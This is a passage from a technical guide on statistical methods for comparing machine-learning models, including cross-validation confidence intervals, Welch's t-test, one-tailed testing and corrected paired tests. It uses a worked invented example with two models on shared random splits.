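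*Nested cross-validation*, from Bates and colleagues, holds out one fold, runs a complete cross-validation on the rest, and compares the resulting estimate with the average loss on the held-out fold. The squared difference reflects both the error of the cross-validation estimate and the noise in the held-out fold. This noise is easy to calculate, so the method subtracts it. The average over folds, and over many ways of drawing the folds, directly estimates how wrong cross-validation tends to be. With five folds, each way of drawing them requires training 25 models.

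### How often the intervals cover the true value

The largest comparison of such methods is the benchmark by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, which tested 13 methods on 19 data sources, ten for two-class problems and nine for regression. Most of the sources were simulators, some modelled on real datasets, because the design required millions of examples from each. The researchers drew 500 separate datasets of each size from every source, with sizes ranging from 100 to 10,000 examples. They trained models, calculated 95% intervals, and checked the intervals against performance on 100,000 further examples. The main experiment took more than 135 years of processor time.

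They first discarded methods with average coverage below 85% or with intervals about twice as wide as necessary. Three regression sources, with features such as extreme outliers and highly correlated inputs, defeated every method, and they analysed those separately. The three best methods on the remaining sources were the corrected interval described above, Conservative-Z and nested cross-validation. Their recommendations depend on the size of the dataset:

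| Examples | Method | Settings | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Nested cross-validation | 5 folds, at least 25 repetitions | 625 or more |
| Up to 100 | Conservative-Z | 25 halvings, at least 10 splits each | 510 or more |
| More | Corrected interval | At least 25 random splits, 90% for training | 25 or more |
| More | Conservative-Z | 10 halvings, 5 splits each | 105 |

For someone with 1,000 examples, the corrected interval requires by far the least computation. Its average coverage was already excellent with fewer than 25 splits, but the intervals were noticeably wider, which is the reason to run 25. This supports ±6.0 as a fair report of five splits and suggests that running 20 more would be worthwhile. Conservative-Z had slightly better coverage and somewhat wider intervals. Unlike nested cross-validation, both methods could in principle handle scores that are not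 averages over examples, such as AUC, but the benchmark did not test this.

The 90% share matters because an interval can also miss by being centred in the wrong place. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues checked every interval against the performance of models trained on the whole dataset. Methods that train on half or two-thirds of the data underestimate that performance. When a model keeps improving with more data, as random forests did, the intervals shrink around the wrong value as the dataset grows. Dietterich's 5×2 method, which trains on half the data, had about 90% coverage for random forests on small datasets and much less on large ones.

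Tuning makes coverage less dependable. In a second stage, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues added two tuned models, boosted trees and a small neural network. Nested cross-validation did notably worse on these, especially on the network, though with only three repetitions. More generally, even the best intervals tended to do worse when the training procedure was more random. None of the 13 interval methods explicitly models this randomness.

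Roth reports much lower coverage on real data. For each of roughly 1,800 tabular datasets, Roth reserved half the rows and ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half. Roth then calculated the 95% interval that many researchers report by default, which uses the ordinary standard error and the multiplier 1.96. Only 55% of these intervals contained the AUC measured on the reserved half. Using the t multiplier raised coverage to 70%.

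Part of that shortfall probably comes from noise in the reserved half's AUC, which stands in for the true value. The reserved half is no larger than the half used for cross-validation, so its AUC is roughly as noisy as the cross-validation estimate. If the fold scores had been fully independent, the interval with 1.96 would have contained the reserved half's AUC about 76% of the time, and the t interval about 88%. The observed figures are well below both, so the ordinary interval is too narrow, but 55% exaggerates how often it misses the true value. Roth found nearly the same coverage for datasets of every size and attributed this to the way cross-validation estimates its variance. Noise in the reserved half would produce the same pattern, because it shrinks at the same rate as the interval when the dataset grows.

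In a second comparison, Roth tried six intervals on logistic regression and decision trees.

| Interval | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, multiplier 1.96 | 61% | 57% |
| Ordinary, t multiplier | 75% | 72% |
| Nadeau–Bengio correction (two versions) | 76% | 76% |
| Bootstrap | 67% | 22% |
| Standard deviation of the folds, not divided by √K | 87% | 87% |

The bootstrap here repeats the whole cross-validation on 500 datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original. Roth recommends the last interval, which for model A would be 1.96 × 3.9, or ±7.6 points. Roth calls this interval Conservative-Z, but the 13-method benchmark uses that name for the halving procedure. The recommended interval may be wider than necessary, because even a perfect 95% interval would contain such a noisy target only about 83% to 88% of the time.

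In simulations by Bates and colleagues, where the true error was known, standard cross-validation intervals missed it two to three times as often as they should, or 10% to 15% of the time for a 95% interval. This is a smaller problem than Roth's headline figure suggests.

### A narrower interval for stable models

Researchers who use K-fold cross-validation can also use a confidence interval supported by a proof. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, treat the results on all n examples as if they came from one large test set. For accuracy, they use the binomial standard error for n test examples.

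If model A reached 83% in a ten-fold cross-validation of all 1,000 examples, the interval would be ±2.3 points. This is much narrower than ±6.0 because every example is used for testing and there is no standard deviation to estimate from a handful of scores. Like Fava's, this interval is for the average true accuracy of the models trained in the cross-validation.

The proof requires the learning procedure to be *stable*. Roughly, replacing one training example must change the loss on a test example very little, ignoring any change that is the same for all test examples. In the usual case, the average squared change must shrink faster than 1/n as the dataset size n grows. Earlier work proved this kind of stability for nearest-neighbour methods, some decision trees and ensembles, and neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent under certain conditions.

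Bayle and colleagues tested the interval on particle-physics and flight-delay data, drawing 500 training sets at each of several sizes from 700 to 11,000. They chose stable settings, such as strong regularisation and shallow trees. Their interval had coverage close to 95% and was the narrowest in every comparison. The uncorrected interval from repeated random splits always had coverage significantly below 95%. The interval from a single split was valid but much wider.

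The 13-method benchmark was less favourable to this interval. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found it consistently narrow and generally good, but its coverage was somewhat too low. For decision trees with default settings, coverage fell as the number of folds increased. They suspect that such trees change too much when a single training example changes. The interval is therefore reasonable for a well-regularised model under K-fold cross-validation, but risky for a model whose behaviour changes with each training run.

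### Overlapping intervals

With the same correction, baseline B's interval is 80.6 ± 3.6, or 77.0% to 84.2%. It lies entirely inside A's, which runs from 77.0% to 89.0%. Overlapping intervals cannot establish whether the models differ.

Two independent means can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the means exceeds the sum of their half-widths. The half-width of the interval for the difference is smaller than that sum, because standard errors a and b combine to √(a² + b²), not a + b. If each mean has an interval of ±4 points, the interval for their difference is about ±5.7. With a lead of 6 points, that interval excludes zero, although the separate intervals overlap until the lead reaches 8.

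Comparing separate intervals is even more misleading here because the researcher ran A and B on the same splits. Each interval includes the noise from some test parts being easier than others, and most of that noise cancels when she subtracts one model's score from the other's on each split. If B had scored exactly two points below A on every split, the intervals would be 83.0 ± 6.0 and 81.0 ± 6.0, which overlap from 77.0 to 87.0 even though A scored higher every time.

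She should therefore calculate an interval for the difference itself. The five differences have a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 4.3, so the corrected standard error, which the corrected resampled t-test also uses, is √(4.3 × 0.311) = 1.16 points. The interval is 2.4 ± 3.2, or −0.8 to 5.6. It includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference, but also with a lead of more than five points. With this much noise, a lead of 3.3 points would have excluded zero, whereas the separate intervals would have overlapped until the lead reached about 9.6.

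Intervals for the difference between two models can be too narrow even when the intervals for each model alone are good. Bayle and colleagues found this when they repeated their experiments with a less regularised neural network and a forest of deeper trees. Their intervals for single models remained good, but they found false differences more than 5% of the time with every method of comparing two models except the one based on a single split. This happens because two models often get the same examples right, so the difference between their losses varies little from one example to the next, and the same amount of instability in training is large relative to that variation. Fava also warns that intervals based on the normal approximation may contain the true difference too rarely when comparing two models. The interval from −0.8 to 5.6 could therefore be too narrow if A or B is unstable.

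### Wording for a paper

A clear report names the quantity after every ±, gives the number of trials, and states how the author calculated the interval. For the invented case it could read:

> We ran both models on the same five random splits of 1,000 examples (800 training, 100 validation, 100 test). Mean test accuracy was 83.0% for A (standard deviation across splits 3.9 points; 95% confidence interval 77.0% to 89.0%) and 80.6% for B (standard deviation 2.3 points; 95% confidence interval 77.0% to 84.2%). The mean difference was 2.4 points in favour of A (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 5.6). All intervals use the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the Nadeau–Bengio correction for overlapping splits, with a test-to-training ratio of 100/900.

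If there is room for only one interval, it should be the one for the difference, since the paper's claim is about the difference. In a table with many models, the standard deviation can go after the ± as long as the caption names it.

The ten individual scores belong in an appendix. They take up two lines, and readers who prefer another correction can use them to calculate a different interval. They also reveal problems that a mean and an interval can hide, such as a run that failed to learn. When scores are close to 100%, the upper end of a t interval may exceed 100%. This is a sign that the method does not suit those scores, and cutting the interval off at 100% does not fix that.

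## The one-tailed Welch's t-test

Welch's t-test compares the means of two independent sets of scores without assuming that the sets have equal variances. The one-tailed form tests only whether the new model is better than the baseline. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends Welch's test for reinforcement learning, where scores vary widely from seed to seed. The test does not account for which split each score came from, so in the invented case it treats A's five scores and B's five as ten unrelated results.

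### The calculation

The test statistic is the difference between the two means, divided by its standard error:

t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).

Here s² is the variance of a model's scores and n is the number of scores. The p-value comes from Student's t distribution, and the Welch–Satterthwaite formula gives the degrees of freedom:

df = (s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [(s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1)].

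For the invented case, the calculation has four steps.

1. A's variance divided by five is 15/5 = 3.00, and B's is 5.3/5 = 1.06. They add up to 4.06, so the standard error is √4.06 = 2.01 points.
2. The lead of 2.4 points divided by 2.01 gives t = 1.19.
3. The degrees of freedom are 4.06² / (3.00²/4 + 1.06²/4) = 6.5.
4. A t distribution with 6.5 degrees of freedom exceeds 1.19 with probability 0.14, which is the one-tailed p-value.

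If the two models were equally good and the test's assumptions held, A would lead by this much or more in about one experiment in seven. A would need to lead by about 3.9 points to reach p = 0.05 with the same variances.

In Python's SciPy library, the call is `ttest_ind(A, B, equal_var=False, alternative="greater")`. Both options are needed because SciPy assumes equal variances and runs a two-tailed test by default.

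### Why not assume equal variances?

The older Student's t-test pools the two variances into one. When both models have the same number of runs, this gives the same standard error and t as Welch's test, and only the degrees of freedom differ. For two sets of five scores, Student's test always uses eight degrees of freedom, while Welch's uses between four and eight, depending on how unequal the variances are. In the invented case, Student's one-tailed p-value is 0.134 and Welch's is 0.138.

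The gap is larger when one model's scores vary far more than the other's. Yue (2025), in *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale*, compared a standard Transformer with a new way of training agents to use memory. On one task, the new method's mean success rate over five runs was 99.8% (90% confidence interval ±0.4 points), and the Transformer's was 20.8% (±42.2 points). Yue reports a Welch p-value of 0.016, and recalculating it from these figures shows it is two-tailed. Student's test would have given 0.004, because it uses eight degrees of freedom even though nearly all the variance comes from one model's five scores.

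Unequal numbers of runs cause larger errors in Student's test. Suppose the researcher had run A three times and B twelve times, and found the same variances of 15 and 5.3. The standard error would be 1.7 points under Student's test, because B's many less variable scores dominate the pooled variance. Under Welch's it would be 2.3, with only 2.4 degrees of freedom. A lead of 3 points would be significant at the one-tailed 5% level under Student's test, while Welch's would require a lead of more than 6.

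Welch's test is an approximation even for normally distributed scores, because no exact test of this form exists when the variances are unknown and may differ. *Likelihood-free inference with nuisance parameters through normalizing flows* (2026) compares it with p-values from a neural network trained for this problem. In the worst cases, Welch's false positive rate was considerably further from its target than the network's, but the two methods had almost the same power. Welch's test is accurate enough for comparing two models if its other assumptions hold.

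### One tail or two

A p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In a one-tailed test for an improvement, only leads for A count as extreme, while a two-tailed test also includes equally large leads for B. Because the t distribution is symmetric, the two-tailed p-value is double the one-tailed value, 0.28 instead of 0.14 in the invented case.

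A one-tailed p-value is half the two-tailed one only when the difference is in the predicted direction. Otherwise, it is one minus half the two-tailed value, as *Failing the Future* explains. If B had led by 2.4 points, the one-tailed p-value would have been 0.86, and closer to 1 if B had led by more.

The main argument for a one-tailed test is that it matches the decision. Lakens (2016) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to hold weekly quizzes. The lecturer won't hold them if they make no difference or do harm, so the only useful question is whether they help. *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?* makes the same argument about medical treatments, since doctors will not adopt a new one that is clearly worse or makes no difference. A researcher who proposes replacing baseline B with model A is in a similar position.

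A one-tailed test also needs fewer trials than a two-tailed test. Lakens calculates that, for 80% power, it needs about 79% of the sample, or roughly 16 trials instead of 20. Hales (2024), in *One-tailed tests*, argues that this saving doesn't raise the false-positive rate, but only if researchers preregister the test, meaning that they publicly record the plan before collecting data.

This condition matters because choosing the direction after seeing the scores doubles the false positive rate. If the researcher sees which model is ahead and then tests for that model's advantage at the 5% level, she will find a false difference in 10% of experiments where the models are equally good. Switching to one tail only when the two-tailed p-value falls between 0.05 and 0.10 also doubles the rate of false positives in the expected direction. *The Search for Significance* points out that readers usually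 can't check when an author made the choice. The direction is obvious when a new model is compared with an established baseline, but it may not be when the researcher compares two variants of her own model.

Another objection is that a one-tailed test treats a large difference in the unexpected direction like a small, non-significant one in the expected direction. *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?* (2010) asks researchers to explain why they would accept this, which is a demanding condition. If A had scored five points below B, the researcher would probably look for a bug, which a one-tailed test allows. But if she would publish "A is worse than B" as a finding, she is interested in both directions and should use the two-tailed p-value. Lakens would let her describe the surprising result but would require new data to test it.

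Finally, readers may assume a stricter threshold than the author used. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* found explicit one-tailed tests in only 4% of articles, and the statistics blog post *One-tailed or two-tailed?* (2014) calls the two-tailed p-value "more standard". A reader of Lakens's post gave the example of a lecturer testing quizzes that have no effect. At the 5% level, the lecturer would wrongly adopt the quizzes 5% of the time with a one-tailed test but only 2.5% of the time with a two-tailed test, because half of the two-tailed test's false positives would suggest that quizzes do harm. Lakens is right that the one-tailed test has the stated error rate, but a field that switched to one-tailed tests at the same threshold would accept twice as many useless changes.

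A one-tailed test is justified when the researcher wrote down the direction before the first run and would ignore a result in the other direction. Readers of a machine-learning paper can rarely check this, so she should say that the test was one-tailed and also give the two-tailed p-value. This also avoids an apparent contradiction between the test and the confidence interval. In the invented case, a lead must be about 4.8 points to be significant in the two-tailed test, so a lead of 4.5 would give a one-tailed p-value below 0.05 while the 95% interval for the difference still included zero. The 90% interval is the one that matches a one-tailed 5% test.

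### Independent runs

Welch's test assumes that the scores are all independent of one another. Runs that differ only in their seeds can meet this condition, even though they share a training set and a test set. Knopov and Shvai prove this by treating the test set as fixed. Each run then repeats the same experiment of drawing a seed, training a model and scoring it on that test set. The scores are therefore independent, and their variance estimates all the chance variation that remains. The result applies only to one model's lead over the other on that test set.

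Binomial noise accounts for sampling new test examples. A test conditional on this test set treats the examples as fixed, so its standard error does not need that noise added. Knopov and Shvai looked at 25 separately pretrained BERT models on a sentiment-classification task with 872 test examples. All 25 models got the same 82% of the examples right, so their accuracies were close together. The binomial variance was 3.6 times the variance observed between runs.

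Using the same seed numbers for both models isn't necessarily a problem either. In another of their case studies, two training methods' scores on individual examples had a correlation of 0.878 when the methods shared a seed and 0.876 when they didn't, so sharing a seed evidently did little to make the runs more alike. But when a shared seed means a shared starting point, such as the same pretrained model, the runs do form pairs, and Knopov and Shvai analyse them as pairs.

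### Shared random splits

The invented case breaks the independence assumption in two ways, and the two errors push the test in opposite directions.

The first problem is that A and B ran on the same splits. Welch's standard error uses the sum of the two variances, 20.3, but the variance of the paired differences is only 4.3. Nearly four-fifths of that sum therefore comes from variation in split difficulty that affects both models alike, which makes the test too cautious.

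The second is that the splits overlap. This makes the standard error too small, as it does for the ordinary confidence interval, so the test is too lenient, and it becomes more lenient with every split she adds.

The number of splits she runs determines which error is larger. The table compares Welch's standard error with the corrected standard error for paired differences, assuming the variances stay the same as she adds splits. The last column gives the approximate false positive rate of a one-tailed Welch test at the 5% level if scores are normally distributed and the Nadeau–Bengio correlation is exactly 0.1.

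| Splits | Welch's standard error | Corrected for pairing and overlap | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.01 | 1.16 | 1% |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 3% |
| 33 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 15% |

Welch's test is much too cautious with five splits and can easily miss a real advantage, but with 100 splits it detects a false improvement three times as often as it should. The excess caution and the leniency caused by overlap between splits cancel at about 33 splits, though that number depends on how strongly the two models' scores are correlated. If the scores were uncorrelated, there would be no excess caution, and the test would be too lenient with any number of splits above one.

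Ignoring the pairing makes Welch's test conservative on the researcher's five shared splits, but it may no longer do so if she follows the advice to run more. She therefore can't defend using the test on shared splits by calling it conservative.

### How normal must the scores be?

The t distribution also assumes normally distributed scores. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) emphasises that what matters in practice is whether the mean is close to normally distributed. The mean of many scores usually is, even when the scores themselves are not, but the mean of five scores may not be.

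In a 2018 paper, Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five seeds on a simulated running robot, using the same algorithm, code and settings for both. Welch's test still gave a p-value of 0.031. Any test at the 5% level will occasionally produce such false positives, so they measured how often. They repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which resamples the observed scores with replacement to build a confidence interval, gave one about 10% of the time.

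In a later, larger study, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) simulated scores from normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions. They gave both models the same true mean (or the same median, for rank-based tests) and ran each test at the two-tailed 5% level.

| Test | Method | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's | Compares means, allows unequal variances | Near 5% for normal scores; up to about 10% if a model's scores are skewed; somewhat above 5% for two-peaked scores with fewer than 10 runs |
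| Student's | Compares means, assumes equal variances | Same pattern, slightly higher |
| Bootstrap | Resamples each model's scores | Well above 5% with few runs, whatever the distribution |
| Permutation | Shuffles the model labels among the scores | Well above 5% with fewer than five runs |
| Rank tests | Replace the scores with their ranks | Above 10% for two-peaked scores with unequal spreads; very high, and rising with more runs, when only one model's scores are skewed |

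The tests had similar power in most conditions, so Colas and colleagues chose between them based on false positives and recommended Welch's t-test. They advised against using the permutation test with fewer than 10 runs or the bootstrap with fewer than 50. A year earlier, they had set the minimum for the bootstrap at 20.

The warning about permutation tests probably applies only to the paper's version. With two runs per model, there are six ways to assign the labels, and at least two of them produce the most extreme difference. The smallest possible two-tailed p-value is therefore 2/6, so the test should never find a significant difference. Yet the paper's test detected a small true difference in 30% of simulations with two runs per model, which suggests that it counted tied arrangements as less extreme. A permutation test that counts ties properly cannot exceed its stated false positive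 rate when the two models' scores have the same distribution.

Later work supports the view that t-tests are robust to most departures from normality. Urbano simulated 100,000 sets of five score differences from each of four non-normal distributions and applied a paired t-test to each set. The false positive rate was 8.4% for skewed differences and 2.4% to 4.0% for heavy-tailed, discrete and multi-peaked ones. With 50 differences per set, it was between 4.8% and 5.6% for all four distributions. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common rank-based alternative for paired scores, could never reach significance with five differences. With 500 skewed differences, its false positive rate for a difference in means was 63%.

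Skew does less harm when both models' scores are equally skewed. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) reports a false positive rate of about 3% for Welch's test when both groups came from the same skewed distribution, compared with 4.9% for normal data. If both models have the same number of runs and the same distribution, subtracting one mean from the other cancels the skew. The higher false positive rates in the simulations by Colas and colleagues came from models whose scores differed in shape or spread.

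Real scores are often non-normal. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained neural networks with 100 seeds for each combination of model and task. A statistical test rejected normality for 12 of 28 image-classification distributions and 59 of 94 forecasting distributions. The departures were mostly mild for image classification, but 37 of the 59 for forecasting were substantial. Coakley and Gundersen conclude that researchers should compare models with non-parametric tests, which include rank tests. Their data do not establish this, because they did not measure how often any comparison test gives the wrong result on such scores. In the simulations that did measure this, rank tests often did worse than t-tests when the two models' distributions differed.

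### Models that sometimes fail

The rates from Colas and colleagues are for two-tailed tests, and a one-tailed test can do much worse when a model occasionally fails to learn. Suppose A scores about 85% in nine runs out of ten and 55% in the tenth, so its true average is 82%. B always scores close to 82%. Apart from A's failures, each model's scores have a standard deviation of one point. The true averages are equal, but five runs of A include no failure 59% of the time (0.9^5). A then appears to be about three points better, with very little spread, and the lead is nearly always significant under Welch's test. The false positive rate is therefore close to 59% instead of 5%.

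When a failure is missing from A's sample, A's mean rises and its variance shrinks, so the test is biased in favour of A, the less reliable model. If A were the baseline and B the new model, the one-tailed test would almost never show a false improvement.

This can happen with real models. The standard model in Yue's experiment had a mean of 20.8% with an interval of ±42.2, which is possible only if one of its five runs succeeded almost perfectly and the other four failed almost completely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which also prefers Welch's test to Student's for small independent samples, warns that coding agents' results may split in the same way between complete success and early failure.

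No test can detect failures that did not occur in the runs. Colas and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold, such as 0.01, when the distribution is uncertain. In the invented case, that would raise the lead A needs from 3.9 to about 6.2 points. The stricter threshold would protect against moderate skew but not against rare failures like those in the example above, where A appears to lead by nearly five standard errors. The only real remedy is to do more runs, and the paper should report how many of them failed.

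### When to use it

Welch's test is the right choice when a researcher trains each model several times with new seeds on a fixed training set, scores every run on the same official test set, and wants to know which model is better on that test set. It also works when two research groups have each published the score of every run on that test set and the runs cannot be paired, even if one group has more runs than the other. Each model should have at least five runs, and more if any run has failed to learn.

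If the ten scores in the invented case had come from ten such runs, 0.14 would be a reasonable p-value for A's lead on that test set. But they came from five shared random splits, so the researcher needs a paired test that also allows for the overlap between the splits.

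## Tests for models run on the same splits

A *paired test* uses the score differences between two models run on the same splits. In the invented example, A's leads over B are 5, 0, 4, 1 and 2 points. Split 4 was hard for both models, and subtracting B's score from A's removes most of the effect of that shared difficulty.

### The ordinary paired t-test

The simplest paired test divides the mean difference by its ordinary standard error:

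t = mean difference / (s / √K),

where s is the standard deviation of the K differences. Here the mean is 2.4 points, s is 2.07 and K is 5, so the standard error is 0.93 and t is 2.59. With four degrees of freedom, the one-tailed p-value is 0.030 and the two-tailed p-value is 0.061. In SciPy, the call is `ttest_rel(A, B, alternative="greater")`.

Welch's test gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.14 for the same ten scores. The lead is still 2.4 points, but pairing cuts the standard error from 2.01 to 0.93.

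The test treats the five differences as independent even though the splits share examples, so a researcher who stopped here could report a significant improvement that the data don't support. If her 1,000 examples happen to suit A, they will tend to favour A on every split. Taking differences doesn't remove this luck, because it affects the differences themselves. The two-tailed false positive rate is the share of experiments in which the ordinary 95% interval misses the true difference. With a correlation of 0.1 between the differences, that rate rises from about 9% with five splits to 57% with 100.

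### The corrected resampled t-test

The corrected resampled t-test uses the Nadeau–Bengio standard error, which allows for the overlap:

t = mean difference / (s × √(1/K + n_test / n_train)).

The factor under the square root is 1/5 + 100/900 = 0.311, as it was for the confidence interval. The standard error rises to 1.16 points and t falls to 2.08, while the degrees of freedom stay at four. SciPy has no built-in version of this test, but `scipy.stats.t.sf(2.08, 4)` returns the one-tailed p-value.

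| Test | Standard error | t | One-tailed p | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welch's | 2.01 | 1.19 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary paired | 0.93 | 2.59 | 0.030 | 0.061 |
| Corrected resampled | 1.16 | 2.08 | 0.053 | 0.107 |

Only one of the six p-values is below 0.05, and it comes from the test that ignores the overlap. A researcher who tried all three tests and reported the smallest p-value would have a false positive rate at least as high as the most lenient test's. She should therefore choose the test and the number of tails before seeing any scores. For five shared random splits, the corrected test is the natural choice, and by that test A's lead is not significant.

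The test result is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If A had classified one more test example correctly on split 2, its mean lead would have been 2.6 points and the corrected one-tailed p-value would have been 0.031. When a result is this close to the threshold, the interval for the difference (−0.8 to 5.6 points) is more informative than the test result.

### Dietterich's experiments

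In 1998, the ordinary paired t-test on random splits was the most popular way to compare learning algorithms. Dietterich compared it with four other tests in two experiments.

The first experiment simulated two learning algorithms without training any models. Each algorithm had a fixed probability of misclassifying each example. One algorithm did better on half of the population, and the other did better by the same amount on the other half, so their overall error rates were equal. Any difference a test detected was therefore a false positive. Dietterich drew many datasets, applied all five tests to each, and counted the false positives.

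In Dietterich's experiments, the t-test on random splits had a much higher false positive rate than the other tests, and the rate rose as he added splits. A random dataset nearly always contains slightly more examples from one half of the population than from the other. Repeatedly splitting the same dataset measures this chance imbalance increasingly precisely, until it becomes statistically significant. Dietterich concluded that researchers should never use the test.

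The second experiment used real algorithms, a decision-tree program and a nearest-neighbour classifier, on three classification problems. On each problem, one algorithm was more accurate, so Dietterich weakened it until the two were equally accurate. He distorted the nearest-neighbour classifier's distance measure on two problems and added random errors to the decision tree's answers on the third. The paired t-test on ten-fold cross-validation, which had passed the simulation, now had up to twice the intended false positive rate.

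He had already dropped the t-test on random splits, so his evidence against it comes only from simulated algorithms, and the simulation left out the effect of overlapping training sets. Bayle and colleagues later found similar evidence with trained models. As described earlier, their uncorrected intervals from repeated random splits missed the true value too often in every comparison.

### McNemar's test and the 5×2 test

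Dietterich recommended two tests, depending on how many training runs a researcher can afford.

*McNemar's test* needs only one run of each model on one split. It uses the test examples that exactly one of the models classifies correctly. If b is the number that only A gets right and c is the number that only B gets right, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

If the two trained models are equally accurate, each of these examples is like a toss of a fair coin. The statistic then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the two-tailed 5% level.

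On split 1, A got 86 examples right and B got 81, so b − c is 5. If b is 9 and c is 4, the statistic is 16/13 = 1.23 and the two-tailed p-value is 0.27. Even if A had got every example right that B did (b = 5, c = 0), the statistic would be only 3.2. A five-point lead on 100 test examples therefore cannot be significant in this two-tailed test.

McNemar's test did not exceed its intended false positive rate in any of Dietterich's experiments, but it compares only two trained models and does not measure how much the result would change with another training set or seed. It also works only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. For AUC on a single test set, Williams points to DeLong's test instead.

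The *5×2 cross-validation test* is for procedures cheap enough to run ten times. The researcher splits the data into two halves, trains both models on each half and tests them on the other. She does this five times with new halves. Each repetition i gives two differences, and their variance is s_i². The statistic is

t = (first difference of the first repetition) / √((s_1² + s_2² + s_3² + s_4² + s_5²) / 5),

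with five degrees of freedom.

The numerator uses only one of the ten differences because, in Dietterich's early trials, the mean over the folds was occasionally a very poor estimate, which produced large t values by chance. A single difference worked better. But which repetition counts as the first is arbitrary, and reordering them can change the p-value. Williams notes that Alpaydın improved on the test in 1999 by combining several such statistics into one.

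The 5×2 test was slightly more powerful than McNemar's and partly accounts for differences between training sets, but it trains each model on only half the data, or 500 examples in the invented case. It can also fail when error rates vary wildly between repetitions. Neither test was very powerful. On a letter-recognition task, both detected even a large difference only about a third of the time. Dietterich called his conclusions tentative because they rested on two algorithms and three datasets.

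Bayle and colleagues offer a paired test for K-fold cross-validation, based on the same proof as their confidence interval. For accuracy, each example scores 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The test divides the mean of these scores by its standard error, as if all the examples came from one large test set. Suppose that in ten-fold cross-validation of the 1,000 examples, only A is right on 72 and only B on 48. A's lead is again 2.4 points, with a standard error of 1.09 points and a one-tailed p-value of 0.014. The calculation is almost the same as McNemar's test on the whole dataset.

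In their experiments with stable learning procedures, this test was consistently the most powerful, and every test they tried had a false positive rate below 5%. This was an easy check to pass, because they measured false positives by testing whether the usually worse model was better. With less stable procedures, only the single-split test kept its false positive rate to 5%. The researchers also point out that nobody has proved the corrected resampled t-test or the 5×2 test correct. They do have a proof for their own test, with the same limits as their confidence interval.

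### Would a repeat give the same verdict?

A test can have the right false positive rate and still give a different result when the researcher reshuffles the data. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, say that a test has low *replicability* if its result depends strongly on how the data are randomly split.

Bouckaert (2004), in *Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments*, defines replicability as the probability that two runs of an experiment on the same dataset, with the same algorithms and design, produce the same outcome. If a test finds a significant difference with probability p on a given dataset, its replicability is p² + (1 − p)². The minimum is 50%, when p is 50%.

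Bouckaert measured replicability for several designs on four data sources, one with no true difference between the algorithms and three with differences of increasing size. The last column of the table gives the lowest average replicability across the sources, converted to a probability.

| Design | Test | False positive rate | Same verdict on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | Rank test | 14.8% | 67% |
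| K-fold, once | Rank test | 11.0% | 73% |
| Repeated K-fold, every fold result | Rank test | 55.2% | 81% |
| Repeated K-fold, sorted averages | Rank test | 4.1% | 90% |
| Repeated K-fold, sorted averages | Sign test | 5.0% | 88% |
| Repeated K-fold, sorted averages | t-test | 4.5% | 91% |

To compute the sorted averages, Bouckaert sorts the K differences within each repetition. He averages the largest differences from all repetitions, then the second largest, and so on, and tests the K averages. This design did best overall with a t-test, although its justification is empirical.

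The third row shows that a repeatable result can still be wrong. Every repeat uses the same dataset, so if the dataset happens to favour one model, a test that ignores the overlap will keep finding the same false difference. Extra splits make the result more repeatable, while the correction keeps false positives down. Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) reports that Bouckaert and Frank found the 5×2 test unsatisfactory on these grounds and chose the corrected resampled t-test.

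In the invented case, the corrected one-tailed p-value of 0.053 is so close to the threshold that five new splits of the same 1,000 examples could easily reverse the conclusion.

### What the correction costs

As the researcher adds splits, the ordinary t statistic grows without limit, but the corrected one levels off because the term n_test/n_train doesn't change. The table shows both statistics for the invented case, assuming the mean and standard deviation of the differences stay at 2.4 and 2.07 points.

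| Splits | Ordinary paired t | Corrected t |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.59 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 3.66 | 2.52 |
| 20 | 5.18 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 11.6 | 3.33 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 3.47 |

A lead of 2.4 points would become significant with a few more splits. With the same standard deviation, a lead below about 1.1 points would not be significant in a one-tailed test at the 5% level, however many splits were run.

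Eve and colleagues measured this drawback on real data, using their lymph-node images, some of which contain tumour tissue. They compared three image networks in pairs at five training sizes, from 24 to 640 images. The benchmarking set showed a true difference in 14 of these 15 comparisons. They then applied the two-tailed corrected test within each of 50 small study sets and counted how often it detected the difference in the right direction.

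With 20 splits, the test had zero power in nine of the 14 comparisons: it did not detect the true difference in any of the 50 study sets. In 11 of the 14, its power stayed at or below 10% for every number of splits from two to 20. Its highest power with 20 splits was 32%. The averages themselves did much better, as these five comparisons show.

| Better and worse network | Training images | True lead (points) | 20-split averages in the right order | Corrected test significant |
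|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, WideResNet101 | 80 | 6.7 | 100% | 6% |
| MobileNetV2, WideResNet101 | 240 | 3.4 | 100% | 0% |
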